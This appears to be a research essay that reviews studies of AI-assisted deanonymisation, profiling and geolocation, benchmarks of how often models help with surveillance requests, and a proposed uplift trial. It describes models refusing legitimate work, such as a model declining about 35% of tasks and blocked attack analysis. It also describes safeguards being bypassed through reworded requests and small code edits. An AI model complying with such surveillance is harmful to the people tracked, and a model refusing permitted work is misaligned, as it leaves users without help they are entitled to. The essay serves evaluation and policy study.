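If each attempt costs $1 to $4, failed attempts raise the cost of a correct identification to between $1.50 and $6 at the Hacker News success rate, and to between about $3.70 and $14.70 at the rate for the scientists. Both are far less than an investigator would charge for several hours of work. Lermen and colleagues argue that a skilled person could find the same clues, and that models threaten pseudonyms because they do so cheaply.

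To work on a larger scale, the team built a second system that searches two sets of profiles for people who appear in both. When it linked Hacker News users to LinkedIn, it found 45.1% of the matches at a setting where 99% of its answers were right. An older method, adapted from research on film ratings, found 0.1%. On a harder task, matching people across Reddit's film communities, the new system found only 2.8% at the same setting. It also needs custom software and a large stock of candidate profiles, so it requires the data and engineering that the simple agent had largely avoided.

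### From a name to a dossier

Most people use their real names somewhere, which makes profiling them easier. The agent in *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts with little more than a person's name and affiliation, which a stranger might find on Google Scholar. It produces a profile within 10 minutes for under $3, with more than 90% of the facts correct, and it outperformed human analysts.

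An accuracy of 90% is impressive for a machine, but the remaining errors could harm the people profiled. A profile with 20 facts would contain two mistakes on average, and if the mistakes were independent, only about one profile in eight would have none. The figure is the share of reported facts that are true, and it doesn't measure how much of a person's life the agent found.

Much of the information about a person is posted by other people and institutions. A university announces its scholarship winners, or an employer posts photos from a conference, and the page stays up for years. Chen and colleagues point out that these publishers mean no harm and often see no reason to delete anything. Posting little about oneself therefore offers only partial protection, much as other people's phone records expose those who are careful with their own.

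*Social-HUMINT* (Casoria and Romano, 2026) describes a system that reads a person's public Facebook and LinkedIn pages and also infers things the person hasn't stated, such as how careful they are about security. Casoria and Romano tested it on 14 consenting cybersecurity professionals from their own network. Each profile took about eight and a half minutes and cost between 14 and 18 cents.

The participants then checked the results. The system had found 711 of 736 facts and got 15 others wrong. A conventional name-recognition program, given the same pages, found 536 facts but also returned 4,930 false ones. Programmers previously had to write separate rules for reading each website and rewrite them whenever the site changed its layout. A language model can make sense of the raw page by itself, which lowers the skill barrier by removing much of that work.

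Participants' average score for the inferences, 4.73 out of 5, is less convincing because people readily agree with descriptions of themselves, especially flattering ones such as "technically sophisticated". Casoria and Romano accept that independent checks would reduce this bias. A ranking test gave a stronger result. Participants ranked four possible topics or approaches in each of 12 questions, and the system predicted their first choice about 52% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Such predictions would help a fraudster write a persuasive message, but they don't show who the person knows.

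Casoria and Romano conclude that the cost and expertise barriers to large-scale profiling "have collapsed". The evidence on cost is good, at least for people with detailed public profiles, but there is much less evidence on expertise, because computer scientists designed and ran the systems in all three studies. None of the teams reports giving its system to a novice. Lermen and colleagues' first agent comes closest to something a non-programmer could use, since it mostly needs a written description and a model that can search the web.

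### The price of 10,000 profiles

The table multiplies each study's cost by 10,000. The times assume that the system handles one person after another.

| Study | Starting point | Cost of 10,000 profiles | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casoria and Romano | A named person's Facebook and LinkedIn pages | $1,400 to $1,800 | 59 days |
| Chen and colleagues | A name and affiliation | Under $30,000 | Up to 69 days |
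| Lermen and colleagues | Posts with no name attached | $10,000 to $40,000 | Minutes each |

The prices differ partly because reading two known pages is much less work than searching the whole web for an unknown author. But even the highest price is less than half of what Pinal County paid for Tangles and Webloc, and many individuals could afford the lowest.

Those totals include the cost of failed attempts. At the Hacker News rates, 10,000 attempts would yield about 6,700 correct names and 740 wrong ones. At the rates for the scientists' interviews, they would yield about 2,700 correct and 600 wrong, though a sample of 33 is too small for much confidence in either number. The user can't tell which names are wrong without checking. Checking all 10,000 profiles at five minutes each would take 833 hours, or about 21 working weeks. At $30 an hour, that would cost about $25,000, many times the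 cost of producing the profiles with Casoria and Romano's system.

Results would also get worse if many of the targets had no public profile. Suppose half of the 10,000 had none, and the agent gave a wrong name for them as often as it did for the Hacker News users. It would then make about 3,300 correct identifications and still 740 wrong ones, so nearly one in five of its answers would name the wrong person.

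Time is less of an obstacle, because a user can run many agents at once. Collecting the pages is harder because Casoria and Romano's system reads Facebook and LinkedIn through logged-in accounts, and both sites limit how fast an account can view pages and ban accounts that behave like bots. Reading 14 profiles would attract little attention, but reading a million would take one session 16 years, or 1,000 sessions about six days. The sites would have a good chance of noticing 1,000 accounts that never stop reading. The 14-to-18-cent price covers only model use, so replacing banned accounts would cost extra.

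### Why profiles don't add up to a map

Ten thousand detailed profiles contain little information about the ties between the people they describe. The group has 49,995,000 possible pairs, and two people whose profiles list the same employer, university and love of sailing may never have met.

In the earlier example of five people, perfectly accurate profiles could list everyone's job, home town and hobbies without showing that Dev talks to Ana, the one tie that keeps the network connected.

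Errors also compound when an analyst links people together. If 90% of identifications are right and mistakes are independent, both people in a link are identified correctly 81% of the time, and all three people in a chain 73% of the time. With the 82% precision of the scientists' trial, these figures fall to 67% and 55%. A false identification may connect someone to people they have never heard of.

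Social networks hold the missing ties but restrict access to them more tightly than to individual profiles. Since 2014 Facebook has shown an outside app only those of a user's friends who have also authorised it. Casoria and Romano note that such controls prevent people from reconstructing social graphs on a large scale through the sites' official channels. Their framework includes a step for analysing a target's network, but the system they tested doesn't carry it out.

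Some ties remain public, such as who replies to whom on an open platform. An agent that reads the replies could also infer whether two people are friends or enemies, which older software does badly. Someone inside a private chat group can analyse its messages, as the Iranian developer did on Telegram. Either way, the user can map only people whose exchanges they can see.

A stalker or blackmailer may need only one correct name and address, not a map, and can act on them without a police force. The studies suggest that agents have made this kind of targeting easy for people who lack both programming skill and official access, although a determined person could often have done it by hand.

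Relational surveillance is easier for private organisations that already hold records of who contacts whom. An employer with 2,000 staff that runs its own email and chat systems can see who writes to whom and how often without a data broker or a profiling agent, and it can discipline or dismiss people because of what it sees. A manager could probably use a coding model to map friendships from the email and chat logs, including those among employees who have started to discuss forming a union.

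## Tests of models on surveillance requests and tasks

A manager who wants to map friendships from staff emails needs a coding model that will write the program and can write it well. Researchers test compliance and ability separately. Some ask models for help with surveillance and measure how often the models comply (the compliance rate). Others give models a surveillance task, such as working out where someone lives, and score the answers.

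### Plain requests to ChatGPT

Hussain and Vincent (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant*, put 110 requests to ChatGPT's public website between March and May 2026. They used the default model without logging in, which anyone can do for free. Half of the requests stated the task in plain language, and ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of those 55, or 60%. The other 55 used wording meant to get around safeguards, and ChatGPT helped with 40 of them.

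| Category | Helped, both halves together |
|---|---|
| Systems that combine several kinds of surveillance | 11 of 12 |
| Physical infrastructure, such as camera networks | 12 of 15 |
| Profiling or locating individuals | 12 of 17 |
| Inferring private traits, such as health or beliefs | 11 of 16 |
| Surveillance code | 11 of 17 |
| Automated monitoring with little human review | 8 of 15 |
| Disinformation and censorship | 8 of 18 |

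Among the plain requests, ChatGPT helped with all four for combined systems and six of seven for infrastructure, but only two of seven for automated monitoring and four of 11 for disinformation. It helped with 17 of 26 in the other three categories, which include code. Excluding disinformation, which isn't surveillance, raises the rate for plain requests to 29 of 44, or 66%.

Some of the code was for relational surveillance. In answer to one plain request, ChatGPT wrote a program to log a Telegram group's messages, chart the ties among its members and rank the ten most influential accounts. An Iranian developer had Claude build something similar for a group of 244 people. Another plain request produced code for entity resolution, matching phone numbers to names. Hussain and Vincent read these programs but don't report running them, so the code might have failed when a beginner first tried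 it. They also asked for one-paragraph answers, to make them easier to compare, and answers that short fall far short of a working system.

The 33 answers differ greatly in how much harm they could do. One described how to hide microphones in an apartment, which has few innocent uses. Another covered cameras that check whether delivery drivers are falling asleep. A third explained how an undemocratic government might use AI against a protest movement, which a student or journalist could easily ask about. The scoring was yes or no, so all three count equally.

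In response to another request, ChatGPT declined to help suppress the protest movement, but then described in general terms how a government would identify the organisers. A program that checks only for refusal phrases would have counted this response as a success for the safeguards.

One person rated every response. To check those ratings, Hussain and Vincent had two AI models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5, each rate the responses under two sets of instructions. The models agreed with the person on 84.5% to 95.5% of responses, well above the 56% or so expected if two raters each marked two-thirds of the responses as help at random. In most disagreements, the models counted something as help that the person had dismissed as too slight, which suggests that the human ratings did not inflate the total. But the models used Hussain and Vincent's definition of help, so this check could not test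 whether the definition was sensible.

The 60% is not a general rate of ChatGPT's compliance with surveillance requests. Hussain and Vincent developed their requests by trial and error on ChatGPT itself, and they say the set shows what the model can produce, not how often it complies. They sent each plain request only once in its basic form, so the result for a borderline request that ChatGPT would help with half the time was down to chance. In a category with seven plain requests, one different answer changes the rate by 14 percentage points. They tested only one system, and OpenAI doesn't disclose which version its public site runs.

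They also did not compare ChatGPT with a web search. They accept that much of what ChatGPT told them is available in manuals and forums, but argue that it helps by gathering scattered information, fitting it to the user's situation and answering follow-up questions. This is plausible, and it would matter most to people who don't know what to search for. They expect ChatGPT to help less skilled people and states with few engineers more than skilled surveillance engineers, who could manage without it.

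The choice of requests strongly affects the results. *SocialHarmBench*, by Pandey, Le and colleagues (2025), includes 98 surveillance requests and leaves out any that could plausibly be innocent. An automatic classifier classified 6% of them as fulfilled by Claude Sonnet 4, 16% by GPT-4o, and 36% by each of two small open-weight models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Hussain and Vincent ran the same classifier on ChatGPT's answers to their plain requests, and it classified 57.4% as fulfilled. The gap is partly due to differences between the models, but many of Hussain and Vincent's requests also resemble ordinary technical work, which models are much more likely to help with.

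### When only the code shows the purpose

In *The Dictatorship Eval*, the political scientist Andrew Hall describes 138 scenarios in which someone asks a model to help a government or company gain undue power. Some involve mass surveillance, and others involve disinformation, weakening the courts or targeting a company's critics. In March 2026, he tested five models on them: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3.2.

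The scenarios have six levels of difficulty. At the first level, the user asks openly. At the next four, the user words the request in euphemisms, mixes it with legitimate aims, spreads it over a conversation or places it in a document. At the sixth level, the user asks for a small, ordinary change to existing code, and only the code shows what the system is for. AI judges scored each response out of five, and a score of four or more meant that the model had refused or had resisted the harmful part.

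Claude and GPT-5.4 resisted every open request, and Gemini resisted most of them. Grok complied with half and DeepSeek with nearly 80%. But at the sixth level, all five models complied with nearly everything. GPT-5.4 fixed a bug in a social credit database without questioning what the database was for. Claude added logging to a system that gave worse answers to a company's critics. In a rare exception, Claude refused to improve code for identifying political dissidents and targeting them for disruption.

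Hall made the purpose obvious in the code. Real surveillance software may use less revealing file and field names, making its purpose harder to recognise. The result fits the real cases in Mali and Iran, where Claude worked on surveillance systems. However, Hall asked only for small jobs on existing systems. Fixing a bug saves an engineer time and helps with upkeep, but the test doesn't show whether a model would build a whole system for a beginner.

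Hall has since made the test harder. Live in the Future's *The Alignment Tax* copied the leaderboard on 20 July 2026, when it covered 20 models, nine levels and 103 scenarios that Hall had kept private. The table gives some of the results.

| Model | Scenarios resisted |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.3% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 90.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.4% |
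| GLM 5.2 (open-weight) | 46.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open-weight) | 11.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (open-weight) | 1% |

These figures don't cover models released since that date. Some caution is also warranted because the blog lists another model, Llama 4 Maverick, as resisting 0% of all scenarios but 100% of the open requests, which can't both be right.

At one of the new levels, the harmful purpose emerges over a series of coding requests. Claude Fable 5 resisted 22 of 24 scenarios at this level, and the older Claude Opus 4.6 resisted 71%. Opus 4.6 had complied with almost every coding request in March, so much of the apparent improvement since then must come from the change in the test. A series of requests may give a model more evidence of what the user is doing.

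Training on the test may explain some of the rest, since Free Systems, Hall's newsletter, reports that Anthropic now uses his test both to train Claude and to evaluate it. Hall therefore wants future scenarios to stay secret. Secrecy prevents a model from memorising the answers, but a model trained on similar scenarios may still do better on the test than with a real user. Anthropic also has its own test suite for tracking and surveillance, which uses conversations with several turns. It found that Claude Sonnet 5 performed about as well as the previous Sonnet but tended to raise concerns earlier in a conversation.

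Kimi K3's score is surprising for an open-weight model, but it describes the model as released. Someone who downloads a model can retrain it, and its developer can't then enforce the original refusals. The low scores matter more, because a user who is free to try every model is blocked only when all of them refuse. They can't all refuse more often than the most willing model does. If that model is DeepSeek V3.2, they all refuse in at most 1% of these scenarios.

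### Finding people from fragments

A model's willingness to help with surveillance matters little if it does the job badly. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) tests how well models find people from limited information. Intelligence agencies call the people who do this work targeters. Anthropic argues that the cost of targeters' labour protects most people from them more than secrecy does. Strandburg made a similar argument about police and phone records.

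In one test, Anthropic generated WhatsApp, Telegram, Instagram and Facebook posts for two invented protest movements, one in Mexico City and one in Kolkata. In 200 tasks, a model had to work out which accounts belonged to the same person (entity resolution) and whether each person was a target, a target's close associate or a bystander.

Claude Mythos Preview did best at both. Kimi K3 matched the leading models at linking accounts on the easy and medium tasks, but fell behind when the invented users were more careful and the posts contained more noise. A typical task contained about 37,000 words. Reading them alone would take a person two and a half hours, while Mythos Preview finished the whole task in about 11 minutes. Anthropic warns that the generated posts repeat phrases and don't read naturally, so the scores are better for comparing models than for predicting how often a model would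 be right about real protesters.

The other tests used real people's photos and posts. Models had to say where each of 6,000 Flickr photos was taken, without searching the web. They also had to find the homes of 1,697 Twitter users from a week of tweets written in 2010, with a search tool. The median error is the distance that half of the guesses fell within.

| Model | Median error, photos | Photos placed within 1 km | Median error, homes |
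|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37 km | 23.7% | 20.1 km |
| Mythos 5 | 47 km | 23.1% | 20.9 km |
| Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% | 21.7 km |
| Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% | 31.3 km |
| Kimi K3 | 385 km | 16.7% | 26.4 km |

Anthropic compared the models with players of GeoGuessr, a game in which people guess where a street scene is. The top 0.01% of players had a median error of 151 km, the next division 174 km and a much lower division 1,714 km. Anthropic concludes that the best models are approaching superhuman ability at locating outdoor photos. The comparison is rough because the players saw different pictures and could look around the scene, while the models had one still image. The players were also playing against the clock, whereas an investigator might spend a whole day on one photo with a search engine.

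With a median error of 37 km, a guess often identifies no more than the right city. Even a guess within 1 km leaves a search area of about 3.1 square kilometres, which would hold about 31,000 people at a density of 10,000 per square kilometre. A guess that close would help an agency that also has phone records for the area, but a stalker would still need an address.

In the test with tweets, at least one of six models reliably placed 135 users, or 8%, within 1 km of home. Most of these users had named a street, a student hall or a local venue. Anthropic attributes 23 of the 135 to chance, which leaves 112, or 6.6% of all users. The models located only 17 of those from subtler clues, such as dialect, transit lines and local sports teams. To check that the models weren't remembering this old dataset, Anthropic gave them only the pseudonyms of 185 users, without any posts, and no model could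 place any of these users.

The models often tried to discover who a user was, although the task was only to find where they lived. In one case, a user had written a memorial to their grandmother that included her surname. Two models searched family records for the name and found the family's metropolitan area, but their guesses were about 90 km from the user's home. Anthropic had limited the searches the models could run, partly to protect the users, and thinks models without those limits would do better.

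Stronger models are far better at locating photos, with the median error falling from 384 km for Sonnet 5 to 37 km for Mythos Preview. They are only slightly better at finding homes from tweets, which suggests that this ability is already widespread. Kimi K3 usually scores between Sonnet and the Mythos models, and it placed 1.7 times as many photos within 1 km as Sonnet did. A company that restricts its best model will therefore do little to keep this ability from others.

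### Willingness, ability and uplift

A model's willingness to help with surveillance and its ability to do so can vary independently. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 describes it as the company's most capable model to date, but also reports that it cooperated with misuse somewhat more readily than Opus 5. According to Live in the Future, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro both score 80.6% on an older coding test. Yet Gemini resisted 53.4% of Hall's scenarios, while DeepSeek resisted 11.7%. Mistral-7B was among the most willing models in SocialHarmBench, but it is far too small to build much of a surveillance system.

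Uplift depends on both, and also on what the user could have done otherwise. Let w be the chance that a model agrees to help, a the user's chance of success with that help, and b the chance of success with the next best option. If a user who meets a refusal falls back on that option, the overall chance of success is wa + (1 − w)b. Subtracting b gives the uplift from having this model:

w(a − b)

The table applies the formula to four invented cases.

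| Case | w | a | b | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model helps, but the user could easily have found the answer | 90% | 60% | 55% | 4.5 points |
| The model helps, and the user has no good alternative | 90% | 80% | 10% | 63 points |
| The model usually refuses, and the user has no good alternative | 10% | 80% | 10% | 7 points |
| The model usually refuses, but a rival model helps | 10% | 80% | 70% | 1 point |

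A test of willingness would give the first two models the same score, although the second provides 14 times as much uplift. One company's model can also have a low figure even when AI as a whole has a large effect. In the last case, the company can truthfully say that its model makes almost no difference, but if the user's chance without any AI is 10%, the two models together raise it to 71%.

Hall, Hussain and Vincent, and Pandey and colleagues each estimate w for their own set of requests. Anthropic's targeting tests come closer to measuring a, but they test a model working alone on a well-defined task, and a user's success also depends on asking for the right thing and noticing mistakes. None of these studies measures b, though the GeoGuessr scores hint at it for one narrow skill. Anthropic says of its tests, "we do not measure uplift directly".

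The formula treats a project as one request, but a real project involves hundreds. If a model refuses to write one component, the user may get it from another model, an open-source library or a programmer, and still use the first model for the rest. A 40% refusal rate would then stop far fewer than 40% of projects. It could also stop more than 40% if the model refuses a part the user can't get elsewhere.

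### The dual-use problem

Refusals can also block legitimate work, because surveillance software and ordinary software use much of the same code. A bank charts payments between accounts to find fraud rings, and a police state can chart calls between phones in the same way. Reporters who trace the owners of shell companies match names across registers, as the Qom unit did with Iranians' identities. Hussain and Vincent note that people have used face recognition to identify fallen soldiers and document war crimes, as well as to monitor people covertly. If a model receives only a request to match two lists of names, it has no information to distinguish reporting from surveillance.

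Blanket refusal would therefore mostly affect legitimate users. Suppose 10,000 people ask for code to chart ties between people, and ten of them want it for repression. Even a filter that catches nine of the ten and wrongly blocks 5% of everyone else would turn away about 500 legitimate users. The NSA would face the same problem if it searched a whole population for a few plotters.

Evidence from other fields suggests that models sometimes refuse legitimate work. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in one test of long assignments after flagging science questions as cybersecurity or biology. Live in the Future reports that Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, tried to analyse an attack on its systems in July 2026. Commercial models blocked the work because the evidence contained attack code, so its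 staff ran GLM 5.2 on their own machines.

Refusals can also hurt the people states watch. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten commercial models to write material criticising governments and leaders. In *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), it reports that the models were more than twice as likely to refuse when the government was repressive. The study concerns political writing, not software, but a safeguard against surveillance could fail in a similar way if it blocked an activist from learning how a state might be tracking her.

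Live in the Future goes further and argues that models which refuse dictators also refuse to be useful. Hall's test can't show this because its scenarios are all meant to be harmful. The 91% resistance rate therefore doesn't measure how often a model refuses ordinary work. Anthropic measured that separately for Mythos 5.1 and found that it rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics. A company can report both rates, and a low compliance rate on harmful requests is impressive only if the model usually complies with legitimate ones.

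It is harder to settle who should decide which requests are legitimate. Hall sets out the case for treating AI as a normal technology, whose users answer to the law and to elected governments. On this view, a private company should not veto a democratic government's request, particularly when the request, such as scoring citizens' engagement, could be for either public administration or repression. The opposing case is that models now do so much of the work that, without values of their own, they would become tools for whoever holds power. Hall thinks both sides are partly right. He wants models to be able to recognise what they are building, but would leave laws, contracts and democratic institutions to decide when models should act on that recognition.

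Hall's first step seems right whichever side one takes, because nobody can apply a rule about surveillance to a system they don't recognise as surveillance. But it helps least where the law is the problem. In Mali and Iran the state was the customer, so leaving the decision to state institutions would have meant approval. Hall himself says that a powerful official or the head of an AI company can always get around a model's safeguards.

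Some requests make it fairly clear whether the code is for a bank's fraud team or a secret police force. Hussain and Vincent point to signs such as monitoring without consent, political targets and automatic punishment. Refusing requests with these signs would hinder legitimate users much less than refusing all code that matches names or maps people's connections. In the spring of 2026, ChatGPT was still far from refusing such requests reliably. In answer to one plain request, it outlined a system that would monitor journalists and activists, check their posts against a database of their known associates, and recommend action against each person it flagged.

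## What an uplift evaluation for surveillance should measure

None of the tests of models on surveillance requests and tasks compared people who had AI with similar people who did not. Researchers have made that comparison in biology and hacking through randomised trials, which assign people by chance to work with or without AI. A large difference in results is then probably due to the AI rather than to the kind of person who chooses to use it.

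### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest biology trial, which ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Of these, 77 had the internet and the leading models of the time, and the other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. Everyone worked alone on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks.

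Too few people finished for the trial to rule out a useful effect. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Measures of partial progress were more informative. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also ordered their first materials sooner, but they were about as likely as people without AI to order the wrong materials, because the models often gave incorrect DNA sequences.

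AI helped much more with biology questions on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Their headline figure of 4.16 times appears to be an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose about 3.4 times. The groups were small, with ten people doing the written tasks and 47 doing the coding tasks. Models alone often beat novices who used models, so some participants probably overruled good answers or asked for the wrong thing.

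Building surveillance software resembles the tasks in both studies. It is done on a computer, where AI helped more, but it is also a long project in which one failed step can spoil the result.

### Hackers with chatbots, then with agents

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar trial, run for the UK's AI Security Institute, with 157 people of varying skill, half of whom had AI. Each person attempted three simulated attacks, and almost nobody finished the harder ones, with or without AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technical participants. But most of the trial's estimates were too uncertain to distinguish from no effect.

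AI helped novices most with the first questions in each attack. The researchers call this "onboarding" uplift, because AI seemed to give people enough basic skill or motivation to carry on. Half of the AI users also had requests refused, and 40% of those users had to follow up three or more times.

After the trial ended in January 2026, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues gave the same challenges to the agent Claude Code, using models available that April (*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, 2026). It solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with simple instructions that contained no real knowledge of hacking. The human participants had used chatbots from 2025. A surveillance trial that gave people only a chatbot would therefore be a poor measure of what they could build with the agents already on sale.

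### Speed, scale and depth

Trials use artificial tasks, whereas Anthropic looks at real misuse and asks how AI changed its speed, scale and depth. Its hacking cases give an idea of each. For speed, one group went from a single stolen access token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. For scale, another took data belonging to roughly 200 customers of one software company. The closest case for depth seems to be a Russian espionage group that used stolen files to work out the internal design and suppliers of a drone's vision system.

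For surveillance, speed would be the time needed to produce a working map of ties between people, scale would be the number of people on the map, and depth would be how much it shows about each person. The Mali case offers some evidence on scale and depth but none on speed.

These three measures leave out accuracy, so a system that quickly produces detailed files on millions of people would score well even if it attached many of the files to the wrong person. They also leave out the builder's skill, so an expert and a beginner who made identical systems would score the same. Investigators see only what someone did with AI and have to guess what that person would have done without it. A trial can measure accuracy, the builder's skill and what people can do without AI.

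### What the safety frameworks track

AI companies test for some dangers before they release a model because their safety frameworks require it. The main frameworks do not list surveillance among those dangers.

| Framework | Risks it names for tracking |
|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation |
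| Anthropic's policy | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research |
| OpenAI's framework | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers catastrophic risks, such as threats to human existence, and leaves other concerns to the company's usage policy and its research on social effects. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers "severe harm", which it defines as mass death or injury, or enormous economic damage. A map of a country's dissidents could ruin thousands of lives without meeting either description.

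Being on the list has practical consequences. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that, based on its own tests and expert assessments, the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its coming Astra model. OpenAI's framework has no equivalent threshold for surveillance, so no test result could trigger the same response.

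The AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) does require companies that sign it to look for risks beyond the four named ones, and its examples include risks to privacy, to democratic processes and from concentrated power. A company could therefore decide that surveillance is a systemic risk and evaluate it. But EU law limits systemic risks to those specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Every surveillance operation in Anthropic's September report used a model weaker than Anthropic's strongest, so a company could argue that surveillance doesn't qualify.

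That argument is stronger for dashboards and contact chaining than for a national system with live data. Without a trial, neither a company nor a regulator can tell where between the two it stops holding.

### Who takes part and what they may use

A surveillance trial needs at least three groups: people who have never programmed, analysts who work with records but program little, and professional programmers. The analysts matter because they may gain the most from AI. A short practical test would sort people into these groups more reliably than self-reported skill. Researchers would then randomly assign the members of each group to one of three arms.

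| Arm | What participants may use |
|---|---|
| Web search | Search engines with AI answers turned off, manuals and open-source software |
| Budget | All of that, plus a fixed sum to buy a product or hire a programmer |
| AI | All of the web-search tools, plus a leading coding agent |

The evaluation includes a budget arm, in which participants get money to hire help instead of AI, because officials who can't program have always been able to pay someone who can. If this group does as well as the group with AI, AI has mostly made the work cheaper. If it does much worse, AI provides help that was hard to buy.

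Hired programmers will want to use AI, and METR found that many developers will no longer work without it, even for pay. It would be more realistic to let them use it and record how much they do. The budget arm would then measure what money can buy today, including AI-assisted work, and the web-search arm would measure what people can do without AI.

Open-source software raises a similar problem, since some of it, including the free version of WorldView, is now AI-written. A company deciding whether to release one more model should let the web-search arm use everything now online. A government asking how far AI as a whole has lowered the barrier should limit that arm to software from before coding models became useful.

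*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends also testing an AI agent alone, with the same written instructions and no human partner. This test is inexpensive and helps explain the other results. For example, if the agent alone does as well as a beginner with an agent, the beginner has contributed only the request.

### An invented town

The participants would map an invented town. Researchers would generate its residents, their friendships, and their phone, payment and address records. Because the researchers made up the friendships, they would know all of them. No real person would appear in the data.

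The records should be as messy as real ones. Some residents would share a phone, some would own two, and one company would store numbers with a country code while another left it out. Hong and colleagues gave their participants only broad goals and a list of supplies that included irrelevant ones, so that choosing was part of the task. A surveillance trial could do the same by including some files that don't help and asking for a map of who knows whom, which would require participants to decide what counts as a connection.

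The wording of the request would also affect how often models refuse. Hong and colleagues avoided this by using models without their safety filters, so their results show what the models can do but not what an ordinary user would get. In a surveillance trial, researchers could tell half of the AI arm that the police want to map the town, and the other half that a health office is tracing an infection. Both halves would use the same data and have to produce the same map, so any difference in completion would show how much the safeguards hinder users.

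### What to record

| Outcome | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Completion | Share of people whose map reaches a fixed standard of accuracy |
| Time | Share who have reached that standard after each hour |
| Cost | Model fees, purchases and paid hours |
| Accuracy | Correct and missing matches, for identities and for ties |
| Population size | Largest town the software can process in a day |
| Upkeep | Whether people notice a later fault, and how long they take to fix it |
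| Skill threshold | Lowest skill at which half of the participants succeed |

In the hacking trial, novices who finished a challenge were 2.2 times as fast with AI, though the estimate was uncertain. Comparing times only among people who finished can hide a real saving, because if AI also helps weaker participants finish, their slow times can raise the AI group's average. Counting everyone who has succeeded by a given hour avoids this problem.

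Researchers should measure both the share of the ties drawn by the software that are real and the share of all real ties that it finds. For example, if the town has 10,000 residents and 50,000 real ties, and the software draws 60,000 ties of which 45,000 are real, then 75% of its ties are correct and it has found 90% of the real ones. The share of all pairs classified correctly is less useful, because the town has nearly 50 million possible pairs and an empty map would be right about 99.9% of them. Researchers should score matched identities in the same way but separately, because one false merge, as with Ana's prepaid phone, can put the wrong person at the centre of the map.

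Participants should also estimate their own accuracy before they see the score. In the computer-based biology study, people with AI who said they were completely certain averaged only about 45%. A police officer who trusts an inaccurate map may do more harm than one who knows it is unreliable.

Software that works for a small population can fail for a large one. Suppose a program compares every person with every other and takes one second for 1,000 people. Because the number of pairs grows with the square of the population, the program would need about 2.8 hours for 100,000 people and more than three years for 10 million. A programmer would expect this and find a way to compare fewer pairs. Running each participant's software on larger and larger towns would show whether AI helps beginners anticipate the problem too.

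To test upkeep, researchers could wait two weeks and then change a file format so that the software silently drops some records. They would note whether the participant notices and how long the repair takes. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) is a small precedent. In that study, people tried to reproduce the computations in 20 scientific papers, and those working with AI finished sooner and recovered better when they got stuck. But the study had only five participants, all of them co-authors, and it lacked known right answers to check the work against, which an invented town would provide.

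### Finding the skill threshold

The skill threshold answers the question of a skill barrier most directly. It works like METR's time horizon, with the person's skill in place of the length of the task. If x is a participant's score on the entry test, researchers can fit the curve

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − T)))

where k sets how steeply success rises with skill and T is the score at which half of the participants succeed. If T is 70 with web search and 40 with AI, AI has lowered the barrier by 30 points on that test. If even the best programmers mostly fail, T lies beyond the range of the test, and researchers can say only that the barrier is still higher than anyone they recruited.

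These invented completion rates show how the other ways of measuring uplift can disagree:

| Group | Web search | Budget | AI | Gain over web search | AI divided by web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 5% | 30% | 40% | 35 points | 8 |
| Analysts | 20% | 45% | 65% | 45 points | 3.25 |
| Programmers | 70% | 80% | 90% | 20 points | 1.3 |

Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ratio in the last column and suggest five as one possible threshold for concern. By that standard, only the beginners' result in this example would raise concern, even though AI enables a larger share of the analysts to succeed. The ratio also cannot reach five once more than 20% of people succeed without AI. The gain in percentage points is a better main measure here because it shows how many more people out of 100 build a working system.

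When nobody succeeds without AI, the ratio becomes infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a sign of an entirely new capability. But in a small sample, the lack of successes without AI may be luck. If 2% of beginners can do the task without AI, a group of 82 has a 19% chance of containing no successes.

AI gives the beginners 35 points more than web search does, but only 10 more than a budget does. The 10-point difference is the relevant one for an office with funds.

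### How many people

The number of participants depends on the smallest difference the researchers want to detect. Let p₁ and p₂ be the completion rates in two arms and p their average. The number needed in each arm is

n = [1.96 √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

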